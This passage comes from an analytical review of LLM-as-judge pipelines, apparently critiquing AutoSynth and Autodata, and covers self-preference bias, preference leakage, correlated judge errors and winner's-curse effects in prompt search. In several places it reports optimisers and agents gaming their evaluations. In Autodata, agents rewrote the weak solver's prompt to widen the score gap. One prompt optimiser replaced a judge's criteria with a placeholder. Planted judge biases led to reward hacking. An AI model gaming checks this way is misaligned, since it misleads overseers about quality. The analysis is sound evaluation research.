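| Rewrites the pipeline or its prompts | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Kimi-K2.6 |
| Generates the training examples | GPT-5 | Kimi-K2.6 |
| Writes the criteria | GPT-5 | Kimi-K2.6 |
| Grades during the search | GPT-5 (samples), Claude Sonnet 3.7 (code and prompts) | Kimi-K2.6 |
| Learns from the data | Qwen-Instruct-32B | Qwen3.5-4B |
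| Grades the final test | A model the paper doesn't name | Kimi-K2.6 |

Bi and colleagues assigned code to Claude and data to GPT-5, based on what each model does well. This division uses two model families but doesn't separate generation from grading. The final test uses the fixed ELMES criteria, but without knowing which model is the judge, readers can't tell whether it favors the same outputs as the reward.

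In Autodata, Kimi-K2.6 mostly grades answers from the two Qwen solvers, so it has less opportunity to favour its own text. But it also writes the grading criteria and checks the quality of its own questions. Kulikov and colleagues' legal test is less circular because experts wrote the criteria and GPT-5 regraded the answers.

When a model judges model output, the harm depends on how often the generator and the judge make the same mistakes, which researchers can measure. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) goes too far when it argues that such judging is circular by construction and that neither a better model nor calibration can solve this. A model that gets a conversion wrong while writing an explanation can still catch the mistake when it recomputes the conversion, because the two tasks have different chances of error. Calibrating the judge against human verdicts also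 adds information that did not come from the models.

### Does a judge overrate its own answers?

A judge may rank its own answers first because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out that comparing a judge's scores for its own answers with its scores for other models' answers therefore mixes bias with real differences in quality. It instead compares the judge's scores with "gold judgments", which stand in for the true quality of each answer.

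Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, deal with the same objection by holding the answer fixed and changing the judge. Eight recent models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Every model then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing who had written them. For each answer, the researchers calculated

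$$D = \bar{r}_{\mathrm{others}} - r_{\mathrm{own}}$$

where r_own is the rank from the model that wrote the answer and r̄_others is the average rank from the other seven judges. Rank 1 is best. If the others put an answer fourth on average and its author put it second, D is 2.

All eight judges favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. The amounts ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A judge's high ranking of its own answers can reflect their quality as well as bias. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of the competing ones, but the panel as a whole also rated its answers best, so the measured bias was 0.97 places.

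Hiding the authors' names evidently doesn't prevent this bias, and showing them on 200 of the questions reduced the average bias slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. Removing the grading criteria made little difference either. Ansari and colleagues suggest that judges respond to features such as style, formatting and ways of reasoning. But doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so we can't tell from the study which ranking was right. An author's judge might sometimes recognise a strength that the other seven miss.

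Tasks with checkable answers rule that out. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models judge whether answers met individual criteria that a program could verify. For each judge, they divided the rate at which it wrongly passed its own failed answers by the rate for failed answers from unrelated models. A judge that wrongly passed 10% of its own failures and 5% of unrelated models' failures would have a ratio of 2.

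GPT-5, which both writes and grades AutoSynth's samples, had a ratio of 20 on a coding benchmark, even though 97% of its verdicts were correct. This may be partly because strong models make subtler mistakes. But when Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5 with one similarly capable model at a time, using only tests that both had failed, GPT-5 was still 5 to 12 times as likely to pass its own failures. On medical conversations, where the criteria were more subjective, it gave itself about 4 more points out of 100 than a panel of judges did.

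Not all judges favor their own outputs. On the medical benchmark, Llama 4 Maverick was less likely to pass its own failures than those of unrelated models, with a ratio of 0.71. *UDA* (2025) also found that some judges underrate their own answers compared with other judges. In *PADMÉ* (2026), three judges graded records of agents' work that the judges had partly generated themselves, and their accuracy showed no systematic self-preference. But the models weren't randomly assigned to tasks, so differences in task difficulty could have hidden a bias or created the appearance of one.

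For a pipeline search, the size of the bias matters less than how much it varies between pipelines. GPT-5 writes all of AutoSynth's samples, so if it overrates every one by 0.3 points, the ranking of the pipelines stays the same. But suppose one pipeline lets GPT-5 write in its usual style while another makes it imitate a teacher's short, plain explanations. If it overrates its usual style by 0.4 points and the plain style by only 0.1, the plain explanations must be more than 0.3 points better to score higher. Neither Ansari and colleagues nor Pombal and colleagues compared pipelines run by a single model, so their results don't show how large this effect is in AutoSynth.

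### Preference leakage

A judge can also favor a different model because of that model's training data. A student trained on GPT-5's explanations may pick up some of GPT-5's style, and a GPT-5 judge may then overrate the student. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) define this effect as a judge scoring a student higher than an unrelated judge, equally good at assessing quality, would, because the first judge is related to the model that generated the student's training data.

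A generator and judge are related if they are the same model, if one was fine-tuned from the other or trained on its output, or if they belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

For the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of two student models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on each set of answers. They used versions of the students without instruction training, because that training might already have included other models' output. The same three generators then judged the students' answers in pairs on two public benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

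On AlpacaEval, the two Mistral students trained on GPT-4o's and Gemini's answers had these win rates:

| Judge | GPT-4o's student | Gemini's student |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 36.8% | 63.2% |

Each judge preferred its own student, so the choice of judge decided the winner. Li and colleagues turn such results into a preference leakage score, which simplifies to

$$\mathrm{PLS}(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{w_{ii}-w_{ij}}{w_{ii}+w_{ij}} + \frac{w_{jj}-w_{ji}}{w_{jj}+w_{ji}}\right]$$

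where w_ij is the win rate that judge j gives to the student of model i. For GPT-4o's student, the difference of 18.3 points divided by the sum of 91.9 is 0.199. For Gemini's student, it is 18.3 divided by 108.1, or 0.169. The average is 0.184, so the score is 18.4%. This measures how much the judges favour their own students, not the share of verdicts that are wrong.

Averaged over both benchmarks, the scores were:

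| Generators and judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Both pairs with large scores include Gemini, whose style may have been especially distinctive. Gemini also showed the strongest bias towards its students in a comparison with human verdicts on 100 questions. The near-zero scores for GPT-4o and Llama do not rule out bias, because the formula detects only disagreement between the two judges. If both overrated the same student by the same amount, the score would be zero.

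Leakage was greater when the judge was more closely related to the generator. With GPT-4o and Gemini as the generators and Mistral as the student, the average leakage score was 23.6% when each generator judged its own student. It fell to 8.9% when the judges were other models from the same series, and to 2.8% when they were from older series. In the inheritance test, a student that had learned from one of the generators wrote training data for a new student. The original generator still favoured the new student, with scores of 19.3% and 22.3% in two versions of the test.

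Mixing in other data reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it. Li and colleagues replaced part of the training set with human-written answers or answers from several other models, leaving 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% from the original generator. Leakage rose with that share, and they found no clear threshold below which it disappeared.

Leakage also varied with the type of question. It was lowest for mathematics and higher for writing and programming. It affected judgements of fairness more than judgements of completeness. A related judge could therefore favour an explanation of decimetres for its style while still assessing the arithmetic correctly.

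Style seems to account for much of the effect. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style but keep their meaning, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. A judge can favour a style without being able to identify where it came from. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, but a small classifier trained to identify which of three students had written an answer was right 82.4% of the time.

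Leakage also depended on the training method. It averaged 23.6% with supervised fine-tuning, which AutoSynth uses, and 5.2% when students were trained on the generators' preferences between pairs of answers. Autodata is closer to the second case, because its students learn from Kimi's scores instead of copying stored answers. But its training directly rewards whatever Kimi scores highly, so the lower figure may not apply.

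All three generators date from 2024, so the exact figures may differ for current models. Ansari and colleagues' results suggest that models still prefer their own output, but their study didn't train any students. If AutoSynth's unnamed final judge was related to GPT-5, leakage could account for some of the trained students' lead over the untrained model, which was 0.58 points for explanations and 1.07 for lesson plans. Leakage probably doesn't explain the whole lead, since human raters also preferred the trained students. It would affect the comparison with the expert's pipeline less if GPT-5 also ran that pipeline, but Bi and colleagues don't make clear whether it did.

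### Why more judges don't remove a shared bias

An obvious response is to average the scores of several judges. Suppose judge k gives a pipeline the score

$$s_k = q + b + e_k$$

where q is the pipeline's true quality, b is a bias that all the judges share, and e_k is judge k's own random error. If these errors are independent and have a standard deviation of σ, the average of K judges has an expected value of q + b and a standard deviation of σ/√K. With a σ of 0.3, nine judges reduce the random part to 0.1. But if they all overrate cheerful explanations by 0.3 points, the average is still 0.3 points too high. It just looks more precise.

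Errors can also be partly shared, so that judges tend to go wrong on the same items. When their average correlation is ρ, the panel contains roughly as much information as

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{K}{1+(K-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this to nine models from seven families. They judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other, and 100 people had labelled each pair. On the main dataset, the average correlation was 0.391, which makes nine judges worth 2.18 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be worth only 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

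On the main dataset, the panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 67.5% for the average judge. On the other two datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. A panel can still be useful when there is no reference data, because nobody knows which judge is best.

Choosing judges from different companies doesn't guarantee independent errors either. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of answers where the better one was known. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Across all six leading models tested, errors were about as correlated between models from different companies as among three Gemini models.

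Leading models shared far fewer errors with five small open-weight models than with each other. Together, the two groups made a panel of 11 judges, equivalent to 3.8 independent ones. However, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the trio of GPT, Claude and Grok. On a second dataset, where the leading models were less accurate, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% to the trio's 68.0%. Adding judges whose errors are more independent can therefore help, but weaker judges can add enough errors to cancel the benefit.

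Panels can reduce self-preference because each model has only one vote. In Pombal and colleagues' coding test, replacing GPT-5's verdict with the majority of five judges from different families lowered its ratio from 20 to 4.2. Some of the remaining self-preference came from errors the judges shared. Pombal and colleagues partly attribute the improvement to family diversity, but their regression doesn't support this. It measured the members' individual self-preference instead of the panel's, and panels with more families scored no better on either benchmark.

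### Separating the roles

AutoSynth could remove its most direct form of circularity, models grading their own work, without extra model calls. Claude could grade GPT-5's samples, and GPT-5 could grade Claude's code and prompts, although the two judges would still share some errors. GPT-5 would also have to stop writing the sample criteria, because otherwise Claude would be grading GPT-5's samples by a standard that GPT-5 had set. Teachers or a third model could write the criteria instead.

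Changing the judge's instructions is less promising. Li and colleagues tested several remedies on human-labelled comparisons involving GPT-4 and models trained on its output. They measured how much more often the judge's mistakes favoured one side than the other. Warning the judge against self-preference raised this figure slightly, from 17.8 to 18.3, and asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it only to 15.6. Estimating the bias on a separate set of comparisons and correcting for it gave the best result, 7.3.

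A judge from another family is a better default than a related one, but developers can't always tell which models are related. Companies seldom disclose all their training data, so a model with a different name may have learned from GPT-5's output. To check, developers can have two candidate judges grade answers with known mistakes, such as wrong conversions, and compare which mistakes each one misses.

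The final grader should be unrelated to both the generator and the judge used in the search, and it should use criteria that neither of them wrote. Autodata's legal test comes closest to this. Even there, agreement between Kimi and GPT-5 is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent judges. If their errors were as correlated as those of GPT, Claude and Grok, the two would provide about as much evidence as 1.3 independent judges.

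Developers also have to keep an unrelated grader's scores out of the search. If they rerun AutoSynth until the final score improves, that score becomes part of the reward, and they need a new grader for the final test.

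## How optimisation exploits a judge's errors

A search that keeps the highest-scoring pipelines also tends to keep those with the most inflated scores. A pipeline's score can be too high because its samples happened to turn out well, or because the judge overrates something the pipeline does. Grading more samples reduces the effect of luck but not the judge's bias.

### Selection on noise

Suppose AutoSynth tries 30 pipelines that are all equally good, and each sample score has a standard error of 0.18, as estimated earlier for batches of eight explanations. The search picks the pipeline with the highest score. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, that score will on average exceed the true value by

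$$\kappa_{30}\,\sigma \approx 2.04 \times 0.18 \approx 0.37$$

where σ is the standard error and κ_K is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution. Trying fewer pipelines helps only a little, since κ is still 1.77 for 16 of them. The sample score is half of AutoSynth's reward, so if the pipeline scores were all equal, the winner's reward would be about 0.18 too high. That is more than three times the threshold of 0.05 that AutoSynth uses to decide when to stop.

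In this example the inflated score doesn't harm the data, because all 30 pipelines are equally good. When pipelines differ in quality, part of the winner's lead over the average pipeline is real. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give the real share as s²/(s² + σ²), where s is the standard deviation of true quality across pipelines. If s and σ are both 0.18, the winner of 30 would score 0.52 above average but be only 0.26 better.

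A harmful edit can also look like an improvement by chance. By the earlier estimate, a pipeline that is 0.2 points worse than another gets the higher sample score about one time in five. Harmful edits seem to be common. When Hu and Tang had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions, only 4% to 39% of rewrites after the first round improved on the current version.

The main experiment used tasks with known answers, so no judge could bias the results. In each of 20 rounds, a model wrote four new versions of its instructions and kept the best one if it scored higher than the current version. With 16 questions for choosing between versions, the final version scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on those questions than on 600 held-out questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

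Hu and Tang found the same problem in GEPA, a widely used optimiser that rewrites prompts after studying failed attempts. With 16 validation questions, GEPA's results were:

| Task | Gain on the validation questions | Gain on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying questions (TREC) | 38.8 points | 19.2 points |
| Classifying bank customers' queries (Banking77) | 18.8 points | 1.2 points |
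| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 6.2 points | −0.9 points |

These figures don't transfer directly to AutoSynth, which generates a new batch for each pipeline. Both experiments reused the same questions for every candidate, so the prompts could gradually adapt to those questions. The calculation for 30 pipelines does apply, because it assumes new batches.

A noisy search can still find good prompts. In longer runs on TREC, GEPA's real gain was 18.5 points with 16 validation questions and 19.0 with 256. Each test took less computation with the smaller set, so GEPA could try about ten times as many prompts. Small batches may also be sensible for AutoSynth's search, but the winning score is then a poor estimate of quality.

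### How a search climbs a bias

To separate bias from luck, write a pipeline's score as

$$s(W) = q(W) + b(W) + e$$

where q and e are true quality and random error, as before, and b is the judge's bias for or against the kind of output that pipeline W produces. Only differences in b between pipelines affect their ranking.

Suppose one edit adds a step that catches wrong conversions, which raises q by 0.1. Another adds praise to every paragraph, which leaves q unchanged but raises b by 0.3. The search selects the edit that adds praise. It may then use the new pipeline as a parent, and the judge's favourable comments make the optimiser more likely to add further praise.

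A search can improve quality and exploit bias at the same time. Suppose quality q varies between 30 candidates with a standard deviation of 0.1, the judge's bias b varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.2, and there is no random error. On average, the highest-scoring candidate scores 0.46 above the mean, of which 0.09 is quality and 0.37 is bias. Each contributes in proportion to its variance, so a bias with twice the standard deviation of quality contributes four times as much.

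Quality starts to fall when exploiting the bias interferes with it, for example when praise replaces a worked example. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023) by optimising against a learned reward model and checking the results with a separate "gold" model that stood in for the true objective. According to the summary in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the gold reward rises and then declines as optimisation continues. Real improvement early in a search therefore doesn't guarantee that later gains in the judge's score are real.

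Fresh data can't correct this kind of error. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a noise-free example of choosing the best option with a model that is accurate on past data. The chosen option's predicted value is about as high as the best possible, but its true value is zero. This happens because optimisation leads to an option unlike most of the past data, and the model is much less accurate on such options. A judge that is reliable on ordinary explanations could fail in the same way on the unusual ones that a search produces.

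### Biases planted on purpose

Researchers usually can't observe q and b separately. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by adding a known bias to a judge. In their test environment, CHERRL, one judge grades an answer against a criteria set, and a second checks whether the answer has a particular feature. The reward is

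$$J_{\mathrm{biased}} = J_{\mathrm{unbiased}} + \alpha\, b$$

where b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise, and α was 0.5 in the main experiments. The "unbiased" judge may have biases of its own. The name means only that it doesn't include the planted one.

They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for health questions. Qwen3.5-27B served as both judges. Each run rewarded one of four features: particular words, a particular format, phrases of blessing, or praise for the answer itself. They dated the start of reward hacking to the training step by which the biased reward had diverged from the unbiased one and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers.

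Hacking began in six of the eight runs. It didn't appear for blessings on VerInstruct or for format on HealthBench, perhaps because the model rarely produced those features there.

| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Step when hacking began | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessings | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
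| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio measures whether a feature tended to accompany good answers in the first 60 steps, before any hacking. Suppose 10% of good answers and 17% of the others contained self-praise. The odds would be 0.11 and 0.20, for a ratio of about 0.54. On both datasets, hacking began sooner for features with higher ratios. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces these features along with the good answers they accompany, so the features become more common and the model receives the bonus more often. With only six runs, this explanation is plausible but not established.

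Biases that took longer to find could still do more damage. Qwen3-4B scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training and 47.4 after training without a planted bias. With the self-praise bias, it scored 36.1, below its starting score. It scored 44.4 with the bias for particular words and 43.2 with the bias for blessings, so hacking removed much of the possible gain but left the model slightly better than before training.

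A general benchmark could fail to show the damage. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, the model trained on VerInstruct with the self-praise bias scored 10.5, while the one trained without a planted bias scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge favoured some of the habits the model had learned from the biased reward.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) found in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* that a model first exploits the flaw with the highest product of two rates, how often the model produces the flaw and how often the judge accepts it.

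CHERRL changes a model's weights over hundreds of steps, while AutoSynth makes at most 30 edits to prompts and code, so CHERRL's timings don't carry over to AutoSynth. Weight training has to make a feature more common gradually, but an optimiser that edits prompts can put it in nearly every sample by adding one sentence. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B for the rewarded features, it produced self-praise 95% of the time and the required format 66% of the time.

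The distinction between quality and bias still applies, and features that accompany good answers are probably still a danger. Good explanations for a struggling third-grader are often encouraging, so a judge may keep recommending more encouragement in its comments long after adding it has stopped helping. AutoSynth's shorter search limits this problem, but the student model is then trained on a thousand examples from the winning pipeline, so it can learn whatever bias the search has exploited.

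### Cases from prompt and pipeline search

Wahi's systems for optimising prompts produced several examples without anyone planting a bias. In one, an optimiser rewrote the instructions of a judge that graded code from 1 to 5, to bring its grades closer to reference scores. It replaced all the criteria with a placeholder. The judge then returned text that the surrounding program couldn't read, so the program filled in a 3 for every grade. A constant 3 was closer to the reference scores than the judge's scattered 4s and 5s had been. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, and the system selected the prompt with the placeholder, a mistake that a person caught.

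The flaw here was in the program that handled the grades, and a pipeline search could have a similar one. For example, if the program skips samples that the judge fails to grade, a pipeline scores higher when the skipped samples are its worst.

Wahi used a judge to check whether a model's reasons for flagging a contract clause matched a human reviewer's. The judge gave too much weight to certain terms. Although the optimiser was given no information about this bias, it changed the prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed passage full of those terms. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system did not get better at finding faulty clauses.

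Reference data doesn't rule out such failures, because a search can exploit wrong labels too. In one case, an import error caused an agreement to be labelled compliant even though it lacked required tax clauses. The system was marked wrong for correctly reporting the omission, so the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the system's prompt.

*PrefPO* measured how often optimisers game the explicit rules in the IFEval-Hard requests. A typical gamed prompt asked for exactly 65 sentences when the original had asked for at least 50. GPT-4.1 read each final prompt three times and decided by majority vote whether it gamed the criteria:

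| Prompts | Flagged as gaming |
|---|---|
| Original requests | 12.8% |
| PrefPO, told to make minimal changes | 31% |
| PrefPO | 37% |
| TextGrad | 86% |

TextGrad, an earlier optimiser, repeatedly revises a single prompt in response to a model's critiques. The original requests can't have been gamed, so the 12.8% suggests that GPT-4.1 flagged some prompts wrongly. The differences between methods are therefore more informative than the exact rates. *PrefPO* suggests, without testing it, that its method does better because it edits only the losing prompt, which makes bad changes less likely to build up. Asking for minimal changes reduced gaming further but lowered the share of prompts that passed all 20 trial runs from 82.4% to 75.7%.

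These prompts could succeed without a judge making a mistake. A program confirmed that answers with exactly 65 sentences met the minimum of 50. But the original request allowed any number of sentences from 50 up, and the user lost that freedom.

Autodata's agents found another way to raise their score, which was the gap between the strong and weak solvers. Kulikov and colleagues report that the agents sometimes changed the weak solver's prompt to tell it to be weak. This widened the gap without improving the question, and even a perfectly accurate judge would have rewarded the change. The researchers partly fixed the problem by restricting what the agents could do, and they plan stronger safeguards.

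### How well the defences work

Wahi's later system, PROCTOR, runs fixed checks on every proposed edit before a language model reviews it. The checks limit the number of edits and examples, look for instructions to use tools, and confirm that the prompt still loads and keeps its output format. The reviewing model cannot override a failed check.

AutoSynth could use a similar check on its explanations. Where code can find the conversions in the text, it can recompute them and reject any pipeline that gets one wrong. In the earlier scoring example, an explanation with a wrong conversion still averaged 4.00 because it scored well on everything else. Rejecting the pipeline outright would prevent high scores on other criteria from offsetting the error. The check should cover more than the search batch, because that batch can easily contain none of a pipeline's occasional errors.

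Fixed checks catch only the faults that somebody anticipated, and optimisers can game them too. For example, a pipeline could pass the arithmetic check by writing explanations with hardly any conversions.

Separating roles prevents a different kind of failure. In PROCTOR, one model diagnoses problems, another drafts an edit and a third reviews it. Only a coordinating agent can run tests or apply changes. A similar division would have kept Autodata's agents from rewriting the weak solver's prompt. AutoSynth already keeps its optimiser from rewriting the sample judge's criteria, but the optimiser still grades its own code and prompts.

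Even when a model can't tamper with the score, it can learn to tailor its output to the judge. PROCTOR gives the drafting model up to three attempts, with access to the reviewer's earlier objections. Wahi admits that the third draft may be better, or may only be better tailored to the reviewer. AutoSynth's comments have the same drawback, since they help the optimiser fix the explanations but also reveal what GPT-5 rewards.

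PROCTOR recorded 13 rejections or reversals in about 50 rounds of optimisation. In six of them, the reviewing model had approved an edit that lowered the pass rate when tested, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. AutoSynth's pipeline judge also has to predict from the text whether a change will work, so it could easily make the same mistake. It is hard to say how much PROCTOR's safeguards helped, because Wahi's count seems to include the deleted criteria set, which a person had caught, and there was no comparison with the safeguards switched off.

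Held-out cases can reveal when an optimiser has adapted to the cases it was tested on. PROCTOR sets some cases aside at the start, never shows them to the models that diagnose, draft and review edits, and reports only the overall pass rate on them. In its largest test, the pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on 81 training cases and 10.5 on 19 held-out ones, which suggests a real improvement. Most of Wahi's other held-out sets had only four to eight cases, so one case could change the result by 12 to 25 points.

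AutoSynth could hold out some pupil profiles and topics in the same way. This would expose a pipeline that works well only on those used in the search. But a judge would still have to grade the new explanations, and if it was the same judge, its bias would remain.

The best remedy for selection on noise is to rescore the top pipelines on fresh samples. AutoSynth could generate 50 new explanations from each of its top three pipelines and grade them against the same criteria. If the spread of scores is 0.5 points, as assumed earlier, each new average would have a standard error of 0.07. Picking the best of three equally good pipelines would then inflate the winning score by only about 0.06 points, compared with 0.37 in the original search. Rescoring would take little extra compute, since the winning pipeline has to generate a thousand examples anyway.

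Hu and Tang tested a similar remedy. They scored the first and last versions of the instructions on 64 questions that the search had not used. This removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. Stricter rules for accepting edits during the search worked less well. Requiring a statistically significant improvement reduced the real gain on TREC by 7.4 and 12.3 points for the two models tested, because it also rejected useful edits.

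During the search, Autodata's outer loop retests an accepted version each time it picks that version as a parent, and averages the scores. A lucky first score therefore counts for less with each retest, though it stays in the average.

Rescoring can also help distinguish luck from bias. Suppose the winner leads the starting pipeline by 0.6 points in the search, by 0.3 on fresh samples with the same judge, and by 0.1 with an unrelated judge. Luck probably explains the first drop. The second drop suggests that part of the remaining lead came from the first judge's bias. This test misses any bias the two judges share.

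Another option is to look for suspicious changes over time. Wang and colleagues built an agent that reads a training log without access to the unbiased scores and compares early answers with later ones. It detected hacking in all six CHERRL runs, and its estimates of when hacking began were off by 20 steps on average. Monitors that looked at each step separately missed the hacking in three of the six runs. In AutoSynth, a person could compare samples from the first and last pipelines to see whether the later ones are better or just contain more praise.

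Improving the judge would address the bias more directly, but it can be difficult. When Wahi tried to make the code judge stricter, its exact agreement with the reference scores fell from 46.3% to 42.6%. An inexpensive change, making the judge write its reasons before its grade, then raised agreement to 51.9%, but the judge still missed the reference score almost half the time.

### Do changing criteria prevent Goodhart's law?

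AutoSynth uses new criteria in each round, which Bi and colleagues present as an answer to Goodhart's law. Varying the criteria makes sense because if one set gives too much credit for everyday comparisons, a search that uses it for 30 rounds may fill the explanations with them. A new set may give credit for something else, so the optimiser has less time to exploit any one mistake.

*Rubric Dropout* uses a similar idea in reinforcement learning, hiding some criteria during training. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes the aim as never letting the model optimise the same criteria twice. One advantage of hiding criteria over AutoSynth's method is that it can't introduce new ones that happen to suit the current output.

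Changing the criteria addresses only part of the bias. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes hacking both to weaknesses in the criteria and to judges that apply them wrongly. The score in round t can be written as

$$s_t(W) = q(W) + c_t(W) + j(W) + e$$

where c_t is the error from that round's criteria and j is the judge's own bias, which stays the same when the criteria change. GPT-5 grades every round, so if it overrates its usual style under any criteria, the search can exploit that bias from start to finish. Since GPT-5 also writes the criteria, any gap that all its sets share stays in c_t too.

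The changes also add noise, because AutoSynth compares scores from different rounds. Suppose some sets are stricter than others, and this shifts the scores with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. Adding the sampling error of 0.18 brings the total standard error to 0.27. The best of 30 equally good pipelines would then score 0.55 points too high on average instead of 0.37, because the search would partly select for pipelines graded in a lenient round.

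AutoSynth's method therefore mostly changes what the search optimises for. This may keep the search from overusing one measure, but it doesn't stop optimisation from exploiting the judge. Bi and colleagues' comparison with fixed criteria can't show whether the method reduces reward hacking, because it looks only at the final pipelines. To detect hacking, they would need to know whether the reward kept rising after an independent measure of quality had stopped rising.

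Fan and Yoon come closer to such a test. They use three stronger judges and a separate test set to evaluate models trained with changing criteria. AutoSynth could have an unrelated judge grade its best pipeline against fixed criteria every five rounds and keep the results hidden from the optimiser. If the reward rose from 4.0 to 4.5 while the independent score stayed at 3.9, the search would probably be exploiting its own judge.

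*RubricArmor* instead proposes repairing faulty criteria before optimisation begins. That would be hard to do in AutoSynth, because GPT-5 replaces all the criteria in the next round and could bring the same fault back.

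## Whether judges agree with people on subjective tasks

Bi and colleagues tested AutoSynth end to end by comparing a student model trained on 1,000 of its examples with one trained on 1,000 from the expert's pipeline. The two teaching tasks were explaining a mathematical concept and writing a lesson plan that combines several subjects. For each task, both student models and the untrained model answered ten new queries. People compared the answers in pairs, and ELMES graded them automatically.

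| Task | Training data | Human win rate | Automatic score | Human work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept explanation | AutoSynth | 40.5% | 4.25 | 30 minutes |
| Concept explanation | Expert's pipeline | 98.5% | 4.18 | About 5 hours |
| Concept explanation | None | 4.8% | 3.67 | None |
| Lesson planning | AutoSynth | 51.1% | 4.82 | 30 minutes |
| Lesson planning | Expert's pipeline | 95.5% | 4.75 | About 7 hours |
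| Lesson planning | None | 2.0% | 3.75 | None |

People almost always preferred the expert's student, while the automatic score put AutoSynth's slightly ahead on both tasks.

### Reading the win rates

Each win rate combines a model's comparisons with both other models, so a rate of 40% or 51% doesn't necessarily mean the contests were close. A student that always beat the untrained model and always lost to the expert's student would score 50%.

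If raters compared each pair of models equally often, AutoSynth's student beat the expert's student in at most 3% of their comparisons on explanations and 9% on lesson plans. For explanations, the expert's student's 98.5% would be the average of its win rates against AutoSynth's student and the untrained model. Even if it always beat the untrained model, it must have won at least 97% of its comparisons with AutoSynth's student. AutoSynth's student did much better against the untrained model, winning at least 78% of comparisons on explanations and 93% on lesson plans, so AutoSynth's data clearly helped.

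Bi and colleagues don't report how many raters there were, whether any were teachers, whether they knew which model had written which answer, or how often they agreed. Even if the source was hidden, raters could easily have recognised the answers from the expert's student by their headings, bold text and emojis. The three percentages for explanations are consistent with 400 comparisons per model, but even 400 votes on ten queries are weak evidence about other queries.

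### Why the score and the raters disagree

Bi and colleagues plausibly suggest that the expert's data contains stylistic and teaching nuances that people respond to and the metric doesn't capture. Their other suggestion, that AutoSynth discovered aspects of quality that human evaluators miss, is much harder to defend. Wei and colleagues had already written the ELMES criteria with teachers and education researchers, so a high score on them isn't evidence of a new discovery.

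Another possibility is that AutoSynth's student learned to write what judges reward. The ELMES criteria for explanations favour questions that draw out the pupil's own view, often before the teacher gives an answer. In the English translation, AutoSynth's reply to the third-grader contains 21 questions but never states that a decimetre is 100 millimetres, the conversion the child asked to review. One exercise asks the child to convert 5 millimetres to decimetres, which requires the decimal 0.05. In a conversation, a teacher could respond to the child's answers, but this task allows only one reply.

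A judge following the criteria might score this reply highly, but a teacher might find it exhausting. One reply can't establish overfitting, and AutoSynth's search didn't use ELMES scores. Overfitting would require the student model to have learned habits that both GPT-5 and the ELMES judge reward. Bi and colleagues don't report the criteria GPT-5 wrote during the search, so readers can't check how similar they were to the ELMES criteria.

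Chance could easily explain AutoSynth's higher automatic score. With six measures and ten explanations, its lead of 0.07 is about four points across 60 grades. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, as assumed earlier, the difference between two averages of ten has a standard error of 0.22. The lesson plans' averages, 4.75 and 4.82, are also both close to the maximum, which leaves little room for a difference. In ELMES, a 3 means that an answer meets the requirements and a 5 means that it completely exceeds them.

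The simplest reading is that the automatic score couldn't tell the two students apart, whereas people could. This doesn't settle which student taught better.

### When people prefer a wrong explanation

The expert's student wrote the magic-trick explanation with the wrong conversion. It told the child to divide 1,000 by 100 to get 1, which gives some reason to doubt the raters' judgments.

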